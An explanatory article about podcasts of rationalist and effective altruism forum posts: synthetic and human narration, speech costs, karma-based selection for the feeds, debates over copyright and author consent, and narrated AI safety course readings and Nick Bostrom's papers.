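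Both reasons are sensible, but the first would count against almost any change. It may also have affected the vote, because many of the voters already knew Ryan. The poll took one to ten minutes, so it was a poor test of long listening. A LessWrong reader had pointed out in 2023 that what matters is how grating a voice becomes after a long time.

The best clue to the voices in use in 2026 is the name of an Azure voice, "en-US-AvaMultilingualNeural", which appeared that June in the outline of an episode in LessWrong's feed, just before the description of a diagram. The instruction to use that voice had apparently leaked into the text. So Azure was still supplying at least part of the narration eighteen months after the poll. Ava seems to have been reading the image descriptions, which would be a change from the company's earlier policy of using one voice for everything. The leak doesn't show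 which voice was reading the rest of the post.

### A voice for everyone quoted

Zvi Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a blog with long weekly round-ups of AI news. The posts consist largely of quotations from other people, many of them screenshots from social media, with Mowshowitz's replies in between. They are especially hard to follow when a single voice reads them, because the listener has to keep track of who is talking.

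A producer called Askwho makes a separate podcast of the blog, using voices from the company ElevenLabs. Askwho gives each person quoted a distinct voice, transcribes the text in screenshots and adds spoken descriptions of pictures where it helps. For a post about the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, Askwho used different voices for the user, the examples of good answers and the examples of bad ones. The episode of Mowshowitz's review of a book by the forecaster Nate Silver runs for two hours and 38 minutes. The voice Askwho gave Silver was first used for the contract devils in an online serial co-written by Yudkowsky.

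The voices are synthetic, but Askwho does a fair amount of work preparing the text of each post, and warned that unedited text would give "funky results" in ElevenLabs. This method takes more manual work than TYPE III AUDIO's pipeline, so it suits a single blog much better than a forum with dozens of new posts a day.

One listener disliked the voices. Askwho apologised, but defended the "World Weary and Wise" quality of the voice used for Mowshowitz, especially when the people he quotes are being ridiculous. Another listener, who often switched from reading a post to listening partway through, asked for chapters because finding the right place was fiddly. TYPE III AUDIO's version of a Mowshowitz post already had something similar. LessWrong's narration of his 162nd AI round-up, in April 2026, lasted an hour and 50 minutes and came with an outline of 35 timed sections.

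Askwho has since automated much of the method. *Launching Askwho Casts Pro* describes a service in which a customer pastes in a blog post's address and receives the episode in a private podcast feed. The software tries to identify the speakers and give each a different voice. For an extra charge, a language model describes the images. The software assigns voices at random and customers can't choose them, so a person quoted every week on a blog will presumably sound different each time. Askwho had looked for an existing product that did all this and was shocked not to find one.

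### What an hour of speech costs

Nonlinear's estimate of $1 an episode dates from 2021, and TYPE III AUDIO gave more detailed prices in 2023. Azure charged $16 per million characters of text and ElevenLabs charged $180. TYPE III AUDIO estimated that these prices came to about $1 and $10 per hour of audio, respectively, assuming that a million characters is roughly 200,000 words and an hour of audio is roughly 9,000 words.

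Those two rules don't quite produce the company's prices. They imply 45,000 characters an hour, which would cost 72 cents with Azure and $8.10 with ElevenLabs. The rules can be checked against Askwho's episode of Mowshowitz's hundredth AI post, because *A Note from Your DWATV Audio Producer* gives the lengths of both the text and the recording. The text was 128,000 characters, including image descriptions and transcriptions. By the company's rules this is 25,600 words, which should take about two hours and 51 minutes to read. The recording lasted two hours and 17 minutes, so the estimate was 34 minutes, or a quarter, too long.

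Most of the error probably comes from the first rule, which allows only five characters per word. English prose averages closer to six, counting spaces and punctuation. At six, the prediction falls to two hours and 22 minutes, very close to the actual length. The voice may also have been slightly faster than the rule assumes.

The recording covers about 56,000 characters an hour. At that rate, an hour costs 90 cents with Azure and $10.09 with ElevenLabs, so the company's rounded prices were more accurate than the rules it gave for calculating them. At the 2023 prices, narrating Mowshowitz's hundredth post would have cost about $23 with ElevenLabs and $2 with Azure. The short LessWrong announcement would have cost three or four cents with Azure.

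The price difference on a single post is trivial for an organisation, but it adds up over many posts or a long book. Generating the speech for TYPE III AUDIO's first 500 hours of synthetic narration would have cost around $500 with Azure and $5,000 with ElevenLabs. The company estimated that ElevenLabs would charge $800 to $1,000 for Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is about 4.4 million characters long, before any work on pronouncing its many invented words. Azure would have charged about $70. Askwho, who was paying for ElevenLabs and asking listeners to help, still called it "shockingly expensive" at the time of Mowshowitz's 132nd AI post, but thought it had the best voices for narration.

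Askwho Casts Pro is much cheaper than that. A credit buys roughly a minute of audio, which gives these prices:

| Tier | Price | Credits | Hours of audio | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listener | $9 | 200 | 3.3 | $2.70 |
| Regular | $19 | 450 | 7.5 | $2.53 |
| Marathon | $39 | 1,000 | 16.7 | $2.34 |

These are retail prices if a customer uses every credit, and unused credits expire after three months. Image descriptions cost extra. Even so, Mowshowitz's hundredth post would take about 137 credits, or a little over $6 on the smallest tier, compared with $23 for the ElevenLabs speech alone at the 2023 price. Askwho did not name the speech engine behind the new service. Unless Askwho is selling at a loss, it must be paying far less for speech than ElevenLabs charged in 2023.

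A private feed still costs more per listener than a shared one. An hour of Azure speech costs TYPE III AUDIO a dollar, or one cent per person if a hundred people listen, whereas Casts Pro customers would pay more than $2 each for the same hour. People who only want a voice can use free text-to-speech, such as the one in Microsoft's Edge browser. A LessWrong reader found it surprisingly good and guessed that this was because so many paid services already used Microsoft's voices.

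## Which posts enter the audio feeds

Narration costs about a dollar per hour of speech, so the projects could afford to narrate almost everything on the forums. But each project needs a rule for leaving some posts out, because listeners don't have time to hear every one. Nearly all of these rules are karma thresholds.

### The thresholds

| Route | Which posts get in |
|---|---|
| Nonlinear Library, 2021–2024 | EA Forum posts from 25 karma, LessWrong posts from 30, every Alignment Forum post |
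| Nonlinear's "top of all time" playlists | About 400 of the most upvoted posts from each forum |
| Official "Curated & Popular" feeds | Curated posts, and any post with at least 125 karma |
| Official larger feeds | Posts with at least 30 karma |
| Player on the post's own page | Every new post during the 2023 pilots |

Nonlinear chose its numbers based on how often each forum published, how relevant the posts were to effective altruism, and how good posts with a given score tended to be. When RyanCarey asked whether anyone would moderate the library, Woods replied that Nonlinear wasn't planning to, except that it might occasionally remove a post that spread clearly dangerous information. She doubted that the library would ever accept posts with fewer than five upvotes, even if it grew to cover nearly everything, and this minimum would let the community moderate by voting.

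Recent posts can get more votes than equally good older ones because a growing forum has more voters. Under the announcement of the playlists, a commenter asked for a ranking that adjusted for this, and Nonlinear agreed to use one if it ever made another set. LessWrong has the same problem. When TYPE III AUDIO suggested adding audio to old posts with more than 100 karma, a reader pointed out that many good posts score less than that, including many of the sequences, the essays on which Yudkowsky built the site. The company replied that it might cover certain important sequences and invited requests.

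Officially, LessWrong's smaller feed carries all curated posts and all posts with 125 karma or more. LessWrong described it this way in September 2025 and was still using the same words on 16 November 2026. The larger feed was still running that autumn, with new episodes on 12 October.

The EA Forum adopted the same two thresholds in 2023, although 125 karma is harder to reach on a forum with fewer voters. Its smaller feed released 165 episodes in 2025, or about 14 a month, while LessWrong's released 25 in one month that summer.

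None of the twelve feeds that TYPE III AUDIO listed in August 2026 was for the Alignment Forum, so its posts face the same vote on LessWrong as posts on any other subject. Some feeds bypass the vote, but each is limited to a particular writer or organization. Redwood Research has a feed for its own posts, and Zvi Mowshowitz has one called *LessWrong posts by zvi*, which had reached 433 episodes by October 2025.

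### Four episodes a day

Before the 2023 pilot, the vast majority of the EA Forum's podcast subscribers were on a feed called "All audio". The pilot was going to narrate many more posts. At a threshold of 30 karma, the feed would have delivered about four episodes a day, which TYPE III AUDIO thought was more than most subscribers wanted.

The company therefore renamed the existing feed "Curated & Popular", limited its synthetic episodes to posts above 125 karma, and created a new feed with the old name. Existing subscribers stayed on the smaller feed and had to subscribe to the new one if they wanted everything. The company conceded that this was "mildly confusing", but the smaller feed was probably the right default, because a person who finds thirty unheard episodes at the end of a week may well unsubscribe.

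LessWrong made a similar change two months later, adding the high-scoring posts to its existing curated feed and putting the rest on a new one. On both forums, subscribers to the original feed get only the posts that pass the higher bar. A post with 60 karma appears only on the second feed, which listeners have to seek out.

Some people want more audio. Three months after the Nonlinear Library's launch, one listener wrote that it had replaced almost all of their "more vapid listening" and that they would get through an extra 10 to 20 hours a week. Another had listened to six forum posts at five in the morning while walking a baby to sleep.

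### Choosing by ear

Forum readers can scan a page of titles, authors and scores in a few seconds. Podcast listeners see much less, and many of their requests were for information that the forum shows.

During the EA Forum pilot, a listener named Michael asked for the author's name in the episode title or at the start of the description, because knowing the author helped him decide what to play, especially on the feed with the lower threshold. TYPE III AUDIO called the omission "a strange oversight" and fixed it.

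Michael also wanted to see each post's karma to help him choose episodes, since he didn't have time for all the ones about AI, let alone the whole feed. But he worried that listeners might follow the votes and ignore good posts that hadn't won them quickly, and that the score might be misleading if the episode came out too soon. He thought karma settles after roughly three to seven days.

A karma score fixed when an episode is released would often be too low, because many episodes come out soon after the post. Of fourteen episodes that LessWrong released on its smaller feed in October 2025 and early 2026, eleven came out within four days of the post, and two on the same day. TYPE III AUDIO was willing to add karma if it could easily keep the figure up to date, but the LessWrong episodes of November 2026 still did not include it.

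The other three episodes came out 12, 19 and 23 days after their posts, either because the votes came in slowly or because a curator picked the post later. The episode descriptions don't record which, so a listener can't tell whether an episode was included because LessWrong's staff recommended the post or because it was popular.

Another listener chose episodes by ear, playing each title and skipping the episode if it didn't appeal. This was slow because every Nonlinear Library episode opened with the same spoken introduction. The listener wanted the title first and the credit at the end, or at least a much shorter credit. Nonlinear replied that some apps, such as Pocket Casts, can skip the first few seconds of every episode. This would help only listeners who knew about the setting.

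In April 2022, Nonlinear said it would soon launch channels for subjects such as longtermism, animal welfare and global health, but the official feeds have never sorted posts by topic. They sort them by website, by score and occasionally by author, so a person who wants only the AI safety posts from LessWrong has to pick them out.

### A month on LessWrong's smaller feed

The table shows how much sifting this takes. It sorts by main subject the 25 episodes that LessWrong released on the smaller feed between 13 July and 12 August 2025. The sorting is a judgement, and a few posts could have gone in either of the AI groups.

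| Subject | Episodes | Total time | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk, forecasts, policy and effects on users | 6 | 4 h 0 min | 20 min |
| Research on AI models, and tests of them | 7 | 1 h 51 min | 11 min |
| Psychology, social life, parenting, study and markets | 9 | 2 h 47 min | 12 min |
| Fiction, and a discussion of a novel | 3 | 2 h 19 min | 51 min |
| All episodes | 25 | 10 h 57 min | 12 min |

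AI was the main subject of 13 episodes and slightly more than half of the listening time. The rest included a 54-minute guide to the flashcard program Anki, a warning that shallow water can be dangerous too, and over an hour on the background to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. LessWrong covers reasoning as well as AI, so its feed is an inefficient way to follow AI safety research. Someone who subscribed for that purpose would have had to skip about every other episode.

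Episode lengths varied widely. The median was 12 minutes and the mean was 26. The longest episode, "Do confident short timelines make sense?" by TsviBT and abramdemski, lasted two hours and 11 minutes, more than the fourteen shortest combined. The month's audio came to about 21 minutes a day.

The episodes named 39 authors between them. Only three appeared more than once: Yudkowsky, with three episodes, and Gretta Duleba and a researcher who posts as cloud, with two each. So the feed was not a platform for a handful of regular stars, at least that month. (Whether the other 36 were newcomers is a different matter. Several of the research posts came from well-known scientists, such as Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah.)

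A single summer month could be unusual, and the feed has become busier since. The LessWrong feed had 920 episodes by 12 July 2026 and 1,086 by 16 November, an increase of about 40 a month. The threshold hasn't changed, so either the site is publishing more strong posts or its readers are voting more. The extra episodes may not add much listening time. The fourteen released between 13 and 22 November 2026 had a median length of 13 minutes and again averaged between 21 and 22 minutes of audio a day in total. At least eight were about AI, but only one was technical research, on how two AI agents can pass signals through a shared server.

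### How the larger feed differs

The larger feed is harder to measure, partly because podcast directories give different episode counts. One listed 3,317 episodes at the end of September 2025 and another listed 4,685 on 12 October 2026, but a third listed only 1,861 in April 2026. If the first two are right, the feed grew by about 110 episodes a month. The smaller feed grew by about 36 a month between February and October 2026, so roughly one in three posts that reach 30 karma later reach 125 or are chosen by a curator.

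The sample consists of twelve episodes that LessWrong released over a few days in April 2026, seven early in the month and five in the middle. That is a small sample, so only large differences from the smaller feed are meaningful.

The subjects were fairly similar. Six of the twelve posts were about AI, one was a short story about a future with superintelligent AI, and the others covered topics such as animals that recognise themselves in mirrors and life with bipolar disorder. The median length was nine minutes, slightly shorter than on the smaller feed.

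Mowshowitz wrote two of the twelve posts, and because one ran for an hour and 50 minutes, his writing took up 60% of the total time. But he had none of the 25 episodes in the summer sample of the smaller feed, nor any of the 15 before them. A threshold of 125 karma seems to work against a dependable newsletter, because readers who value a weekly news round-up may have no particular reason to vote for this week's edition, whereas a single surprising essay can collect a lot of votes. Mowshowitz needs help less than other writers, though, because he has his own feed and a separate podcast by Askwho.

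The Iliad Intensive, a month-long course in AI alignment, is a smaller example. A post explaining the course went out on the larger feed in April. In May, a post by the same three people releasing the course materials made it onto LessWrong's smaller feed. The materials are presumably more useful than the explanation, and readers seem to have voted accordingly, but someone listening on a walk can't open a set of exercises.

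### Who gains from the rules

That mismatch comes up often because people vote for a post as it appears on the page. They may be upvoting a link, pictures or a good discussion in the comments, none of which the narration includes.

On 14 November 2026, LessWrong's smaller feed carried "The Hackening: Justified Practical Advice Thread", in which Elizabeth asked readers how individuals should prepare for a wave of AI hacking. The episode lasted less than a minute. Podcast listeners heard only the question, because the advice was meant to come from the replies, which the software doesn't read. A listener had foreseen this problem in 2022 and asked Nonlinear to read out any comment with more than 40 upvotes, particularly for question threads. Nonlinear wanted to do this but thought it would be very difficult technically.

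The next day's episode, "Outer space is not consistently big", based its argument on scale diagrams of the solar system. The narration left out nine footnotes and the diagrams, which could not be read aloud.

The oddest case is Redwood Research's first podcast. In January 2026 the group posted the transcript on LessWrong with some notes on how it had edited the video, and the post eventually qualified for the smaller feed. The narration lasted three minutes and 27 seconds, with about two and a half minutes on the editing and only 16 seconds on the transcript.

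Cases like these are so short that they waste little of anyone's time. A minimum length would remove some of them, but it would also remove "Shallow Water is Dangerous Too", which makes its point perfectly well in under three and a half minutes. It would be better to filter posts by how much of their content comes across in audio, which is much easier for a curator to judge than to infer from a vote count.

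The higher threshold mainly benefits writers who already have a readership. Their posts also reach listeners, and if some of those listeners click through and vote, the posts' lead in votes grows. The threshold probably most disadvantages technical researchers with few readers, who have had to compete for votes with essays of broader appeal since the Nonlinear Library closed.

Even the higher threshold, though, admits far more posts than human narration did. Walker read twelve posts for LessWrong in seven weeks of early 2024. At its recent pace, the larger feed carries about 180 in seven weeks, and almost none of those writers' posts would have justified the time a person needs to narrate them. Generating the speech costs perhaps $35 a month at the 2023 price.

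Producers have taken different views on how many posts to narrate. Nonlinear wanted to narrate nearly everything because nobody can pick out the few most important posts in advance. TYPE III AUDIO said that listening would be "extremely long-tailed", with most of it going to a few posts, and thought it unlikely that it would ever generate audio for every post on LessWrong.

Both can be true, so whether broad coverage is worthwhile depends on whether the important posts are among the ones people play. If votes track importance fairly well, the 125-karma feed already has most of the important posts, and narrating the others adds little. If they don't, the case for broad coverage is strong in principle, but an important post with 35 karma is still on a feed that most subscribers never joined, behind an hour and 50 minutes of AI news.

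A LessWrong reader suggested putting the speaker icon on every post and offering to make a narration when someone clicks it on a post without audio. A single interested reader could then get a low-scoring post narrated. This would especially suit old posts, whose scores are the least comparable with today's. It wouldn't help people who only use a podcast app, because they would have to find the post on the website to request a narration.

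## Permission, copyright and the right to opt out

The Nonlinear Library selected posts by karma and turned them into audio without asking their authors. The launch post of October 2021 linked to a form that authors could use to remove one article or permanently exclude all their work. A reader soon asked whether Nonlinear was getting authors' consent. Kat Woods replied that a bot converted the posts, and that converting by default made sense because the vast majority of people would want more readers. "That is not how copyright works Kat!" another forum member, Kirsten, replied.

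### The argument under Nonlinear's launch post

Woods said that if Nonlinear had to ask each person for permission, the library "just wouldn't feasibly happen". She thought more than 99.9% of authors would be thrilled and fewer than 0.01% would not. (A commenter named Linch pointed out that the remainder is 0.1%, not 0.01%.) The few who objected could opt out, even in advance once the library was well known, and everyone else would get the audio.

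One author replied that 0.01% was too low, because they had already expressed misgivings and the forum had fewer than 10,000 authors. They didn't object to podcasts in principle, but wanted to check any service before it broadcast their work and decide whether to be associated with it. This objection stands even if Woods's percentages are roughly right, because authors can want more readers and still not want Nonlinear to find those readers.

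Another critic, who liked audio and was sceptical of current copyright law, argued that taking a recording down doesn't undo its publication, and that a single lawsuit could go quite badly. Jonas_ doubted that everything online lasts forever, because Leverage Research's old website had almost entirely disappeared. Websites can disappear, but a podcast's publisher may be unable to delete episodes that listeners have already downloaded.

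A supporter of Woods thought it didn't matter whether the library was illegal, as long as only authors could sue and the authors were happy. They compared it to founders breaking minimum wage law by not paying themselves. Someone whose data had been misused on similar reasoning said they didn't love it. The commenter eca then described the opposite case, in which a forum adds a small, easily missed box that waives authors' audio rights. eca assumed this would be legal but thought it would still be wrong.

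The claim that asking permission was unworkable held up least well. As alex lawsen pointed out, a team that could write software to find popular posts and convert them could presumably have it message authors first and wait for a "yes". Another commenter said they would accidentally fail to answer at least 20% of such messages. Even so, Nonlinear might have kept up to 80% of the posts from willing authors like that one. RyanCarey suggested a checkbox on the forum, and Sophia suggested a sentence telling authors that by submitting a post they agreed to an audio version.

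Woods was probably right about what most authors wanted. A year later, Ben West of the EA Forum's team reported that the authors it had contacted overwhelmingly supported sharing their work. But the forum got consent for new posts with a sentence very like Sophia's. Nonlinear couldn't have added that sentence itself, but before launching it could have asked the forum to.

### Does it matter that software does the reading?

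One commenter felt uncomfortable about somebody turning their posts into a podcast, but would happily let readers install a browser extension that read pages aloud equally well. They decided that Nonlinear was in effect giving people early access to such an extension. They therefore preferred software to human narrators, because they thought a human reading was more like a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one), whereas software was closer to an "interpretative tool". Stefan_Schubert noted that text-to-speech extensions already existed.

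Lawyers argued about almost the same question in 2009, when Amazon released the Kindle 2, an e-reader that could read books aloud in a synthetic voice. Paul Aiken, the executive director of the Authors Guild, objected that Amazon had no right to offer this feature. In an interview that York University reproduced, he claimed that it might make an unauthorised copy, and that it created a derivative work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2009) described a third possibility, that the reading might be an unlawful performance.

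Most of the commentators sided with Amazon. The Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center (2009) published the view that a Kindle reading aloud gives at most a private performance and makes no copy, except perhaps a fleeting one in the computer's memory. On this view, it also creates no derivative work, because courts generally require some original expression, and simply reading a text aloud adds none. The law professor James Grimmelmann told eWeek that the derivative-work argument had a problem. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joked that parents who read to their children should look out for legal papers.

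*The Kindle Controversy* (Francis, 2020) accepts that the Kindle made no copy and gave no public performance, but argues that its speech was still an infringing derivative work because it could replace an audiobook in the market. Amazon insisted that the feature was legal (ecoustics, *Amazon Says Text-to-Speech Feature Legal*), but gave rightsholders control over it. The Los Angeles Times called this an unfortunate concession in *The Authors Guild’s attack on the Kindle 2*. The concession also left the legal question open, and in 2012 Choi and Fischer told the US Copyright Office that uncertainty was discouraging people from using text-to-speech.

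These arguments support the browser extension, but a podcast is different in ways that matter to each of them:

| Author's right | Software reading on the listener's device | Recording in a podcast feed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | The sound disappears as it plays | The publisher stores a file, and each download copies it |
| Public performance | One person listens in private | Anyone can subscribe |
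| Derivative works | Software adds no original expression | The same for software, though a human reader may add some |

The commenter's distinction therefore has some legal basis, but only in the last row. A human narrator's choices of tone and emphasis may be original enough to give the narrator rights in the performance. But US law separately gives authors the exclusive right to reproduce their work in "phonorecords", the statute's word for objects that store sound, so an MP3 file on a server needs the author's permission or a legal exception whether Perrin Walker or "Matthew" is speaking.

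The obvious exception is fair use, which allows some unlicensed copying, depending on how a court weighs four factors. Charles He thought Nonlinear was at least in a grey area, because forum authors were unlikely to suffer damages and nobody stood to make much profit, though he said it was "honestly ridiculous" for him to give advice on this. Another commenter went through the factors and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the purpose might be educational, but Nonlinear was reproducing the text as audio without transforming it. It also used entire posts, which contained more than bare facts and ideas, and a free recording could stop an author from selling their own.

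Market harm is a weak objection for most forum posts, because few people would pay for them. But Castify sold readings of LessWrong essays in 2012, so there was a market, though a poor one. Copying entire works without adding commentary is much harder to defend, and Nonlinear would probably have struggled if an author had sued.

The same critic cited a lawsuit against Audible, Amazon's audiobook company, but wrongly said that publishers had sued it for letting software read books aloud. Seven publishers sued in August 2019 over Audible Captions, which transcribed an audiobook's narration and displayed the words as the recording played. According to Steptoe, another law firm, they argued that displaying the text needed a separate licence.

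Audible claimed fair use, but Judge Valerie Caproni appeared highly sceptical at a hearing that September, as Publishers Weekly reported. The parties settled in early 2020. Audible paid the publishers undisclosed sums and agreed not to caption books by members of their trade association without permission. It never launched the captioning feature commercially.

A settlement doesn't bind other courts, and captions might threaten e-book sales, while a narrated forum post doesn't threaten any sales. The case still counts against the idea that automatic conversion is only a tool. Audible's software added no interpretation either, and its customers had already paid for the audiobook. Audible had a licence for one version of each work, whereas Nonlinear had no licence for any version of the posts it converted.

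### Creative Commons licences

Castify faced the consent problem nine years before Nonlinear. Yudkowsky had allowed it to use his sequences, but LessWrong's promoted posts came from many people. Castify proposed putting everything on the site under a Creative Commons licence (a standard form of public permission) that allowed commercial use with credit to the author. Kaj_Sotala replied that nobody could change the terms of published posts without their authors' consent, but supported adding a notice to the submission form. In the same comment, Kaj_Sotala declared all of their own posts free to reuse, then retracted this after remembering that some belonged to their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

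Some members wanted a "share-alike" licence, which would have let anyone pass on Castify's recordings. Rick_from_Castify said that the company couldn't run a business that way because people would share the audio for free. One commenter called a business that restricted access to other people's unpaid work a "parasite". Another, who wrote for the site, thought more exposure was a reasonable exchange and doubted that Castify would make much money.

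Castify eventually limited its feed of promoted posts to those tagged with the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone copy, adapt or sell a work if they credit its author. Authors therefore had to opt in, the reverse of Nonlinear's rule.

The EA Forum made CC BY compulsory. Its team had first proposed a version that barred commercial use, but a member of Manifold, a prediction market company, said this would make the company more reluctant to experiment with forum posts. Others pointed out that Wikipedia can't accept text with that restriction. The restriction could also have caused trouble for TYPE III AUDIO, which is a business. West (2022), in *New Forum License*, announced that the team had dropped it and that the licence would cover everything posted from 1 December 2022. He named podcasts among the projects he wanted to protect legally. Peter Hartree announced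 the forum's official podcast on 5 December.

This solved the consent problem for new posts but had drawbacks for authors. An academic warned that some journals want exclusive commercial rights or require authors to take down earlier drafts, and that a fiction publisher might not want a book whose first chapter anyone could exploit. A commenter on *From today, all new Forum content (including comments and shortform posts)* (2022) added that people writing under contract might need their funder's consent, and that authors could no longer control who made podcasts or translations of their work. Elliot Temple quit the forum because the licence would let anyone sell his posts in a book. The forum offered no choice of licences, but authors who wanted different terms could publish elsewhere and post a link.

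The forum obtained consent in a way that was a little like the checkbox eca had warned about. It asked first-time authors to tick a box in the post editor, and later moved the box to the sign-up process. On the first day, the box vanished for some people who hadn't ticked it, and the staff had to reset it. The comparison is unfair to the staff in one respect, because they had consulted members publicly and changed the plan in response. But an author who ticked a box when joining may not remember it years later, and one user missed having the box because it had been a useful reminder.

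### Older posts and LessWrong's terms

The EA Forum did not apply the licence to posts from before December 2022, although authors could add it themselves with a line at the bottom of a post. (There may be a gap of a month. Effective Ventures Foundation's *Terms of Use* (2022) contained the new licence and had a date of 31 October, and a user who asked what covered the posts of November got no answer.)

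In August 2023, the forum announced that it had enabled synthetic narration for every post in its archive with more than 100 karma. Kirsten, who had objected to Nonlinear's approach in 2021, asked whether it had copyright permission for the older posts. The reply was that it didn't, but that their authors would get an email. One author commented that their old writing had already been recorded without anyone asking them, although they were happy with the recording. So the official project had also converted at least some posts before asking permission, but it was now promising the individual requests that Woods had called unworkable.

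On LessWrong, by contrast, authors owned all rights in their posts under MIRI's *Privacy Policy and Terms of Use* as they stood in 2017. They gave MIRI, the site's legal owner, a permanent licence to use the posts for the site's "normal and intended purposes". This basic arrangement probably still holds, because LessWrong's FAQ, which staff have updated since, still names MIRI as the party to the terms. A staff member who discussed the arrangement with a user wanted authors to keep their rights because people had more than once hesitated to post for fear of losing other chances to publish.

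An audio player on a post's own page seems to fit those purposes fairly well. An official podcast is less certain, since the terms mention giving third parties access to the website but not distributing recordings through Spotify. The terms give outsiders such as Nonlinear no licence, and they ban automated software from accessing the site, which, read literally, would have ruled out Nonlinear's bot. LessWrong clearly didn't mind, since a moderator promoted Nonlinear's launch post to the front page as "tantamount to a feature announcement", but the site couldn't give permission on its authors' behalf.

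An independent producer who wants to narrate a LessWrong post needs to ask the author or find a public licence on the post. For an EA Forum post from 2023, the producer only needs to credit the author, link to the licence and note any changes, which presumably include leaving out footnotes.

### Edits, deletions and second thoughts

When a commenter asked whether deleting a post would also remove it from the Nonlinear Library, Woods called this a good idea and added it to a to-do list. TYPE III AUDIO offered to redo edited posts on request. Both were courtesies that depended on the author knowing the recording existed and the producer being willing to help.

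CC BY is irrevocable, so an author has little recourse if a producer refuses an opt-out request. During the EA Forum's consultation, a commenter warned that anyone could lawfully set up a rival site showing deleted posts and the earlier versions of edited ones. They thought this mattered on a forum where people discuss human-made threats to civilisation and might later regret publishing something. A narration can likewise stay in a podcast feed after the post's author has deleted the post. The licence does let authors ask a producer to remove their name where that is practicable, so an author who dislikes a podcast can at least avoid being associated with it.

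It also covers only what the person posting had the right to license. If an EA Forum author quotes a long passage from someone else's book, ticking a box doesn't give a narrator permission to record that passage. The narrator would have to rely on fair use or ask the book's publisher.

LessWrong authors have more recourse against outsiders. The permission they gave MIRI is also irrevocable, but they still own the copyright and can demand that an unlicensed podcast take down a reading. MIRI's terms include a procedure for copyright complaints, but it covers material on the website, so an author who objected to an episode elsewhere would have to contact the producer or the company hosting the audio.

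## Course readings, research papers and reports

An organisation that commissions a narration chooses the text itself, without waiting for forum members to vote, and often knows roughly who will listen. A course has students who need to finish the reading before the next class, and a research group has people who already follow its work.

### The AI Safety Fundamentals courses

BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses several times a year. Participants read set texts and meet in weekly online classes, and anyone can use the reading lists for free. In June 2023, *You can now listen to the AI Safety Fundamentals courses* announced recordings of most of the core readings for two courses. The Alignment course is about getting AI systems to do what people intend, and the Governance course is about policy for very powerful AI. The recordings also included some readings from a more advanced course,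 Alignment 201. Perrin Walker narrated the texts, about 80 in all.

TYPE III AUDIO estimated that people listened to these recordings for about 2,000 hours in the first three months, or 25 hours per reading. By then, people had listened to the EA Forum's narrations, which numbered more than a thousand, for about 3,000 hours. The company called the courses the "big surprise" of its first year. It attributed their popularity to BlueDot's large, highly engaged classes and to the podcast being the top result for "AI Safety" on Apple Podcasts and Spotify.

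The classes alone could explain much of the 2,000 hours of listening. BlueDot taught a Governance class of 350 people during that period. If they had done all the listening, they would have averaged just under six hours each, which isn't much for a course with weekly classes. But most of them would presumably have read the texts anyway, since they were going to discuss them, so audio mainly makes the work easier for them and perhaps helps a few more finish it. The total also includes people who found the podcast through a search. They may never have heard of BlueDot, so they are much less likely to have read the texts without the audio.

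Peter Hartree guessed that an hour spent on the course readings was worth more than an hour spent on anything else the company narrated. He was selling the narrations, but his guess is plausible because 60 of the 350 people in the class were mid-career policy people from the US, the UK and the EU, including some members of the British government's AI taskforce. The company expected another 4,000 hours over the following year, about half the initial monthly rate.

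The search ranking may have depended partly on the courses' new name, which matched what a newcomer would probably type into a podcast app. BlueDot had previously called them "AGI Safety Fundamentals" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). A commenter under TYPE III AUDIO's announcement on the EA Forum asked why BlueDot had changed the name.

### What the course feed carries now

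The feed has dropped "AI safety" from its name and is now called BlueDot Narrated. It carried alignment readings in 2023 and now covers biosecurity as well. BlueDot lists 212 episodes, and the latest are about pandemics. One is an Anthropic article on why the company takes language models seriously as a possible source of biological risk. Another, from BlueDot's blog, covers how AI could enable a catastrophic pandemic. According to TYPE III AUDIO's site, the feed added an introduction to AI alignment in January 2026, along with two readings on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can kill germs in the air of occupied rooms.

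BlueDot needs new recordings when its reading lists change, and Jamie Bernardi of BlueDot praised how quickly TYPE III AUDIO delivered them. A course can also assign part of a long document. The Governance feed included a British government report on the future risks of the most advanced AI, and BlueDot Impact's episode notes recommended reading "the entire document" if listeners had extra time. Forum feeds don't select excerpts in this way, because their software reads each post in full.

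Some assigned texts were hard to follow by ear. For the Alignment course, Walker read a technical paper on superposition, in which a neural network represents more features than it has dimensions, according to BlueDot Impact's episode notes. The researchers studied this by training small networks on artificial data. A student who gets lost in the recording can open the paper or ask about it in class.

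### Radio Bostrom

In August 2022, Hartree announced *Radio Bostrom*, a podcast of Nick Bostrom's papers. Unlike course readings, the papers had no ready audience of students. Hartree planned to record about 20 of the most important ones and then market the podcast, perhaps very ambitiously. Bostrom had given permission but had no formal role. The project was funded by a grant programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022.

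The project released 27 episodes, totaling almost 27 hours. The shortest is a 12-minute primer on the doomsday argument, according to which people have underestimated the risk of humanity's early extinction. The longest, at three hours, is a list of questions and answers about transhumanism. For one episode, the project reused the audio company Curio's recording of a magazine essay by Bostrom, with permission from Curio and the magazine, Aeon.

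The podcast had about 13,000 downloads in its first four months, or around 480 per episode, according to TYPE III AUDIO. That is a good result for philosophy papers, some more than 20 years old, especially after what the company called a modest launch. But downloads don't show how many people finished a paper or whether the podcast reached anyone new. The company raised another $25,000 for marketing.

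At the end of August, peterhartree (2022) announced a shorter series for new listeners, *An Audio Introduction to Nick Bostrom*. He wanted it to appeal to students, government policy staff, technology entrepreneurs and researchers working to make AI more capable. The episodes were hard to choose. Will Aldred suggested opening with "What is a Singleton?", a 14-minute note on a world with a single decision-making power at the top. The suggestion surprised Hartree, who had left the note out of his draft list.

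Another commenter asked why the project was amplifying Bostrom. They liked much of his work, but critics had used some of it, especially "Astronomical Waste", in "hit pieces" on effective altruism, and a listener might hear something unpalatable and form a bad impression of the movement. "Astronomical Waste" estimates how much value is lost by delaying space colonisation, then concludes that safety matters more than speed. Hartree had it on his draft list for newcomers. The objection is stronger for a single-author podcast than for a forum feed, where an episode by someone else will soon follow an off-putting one.

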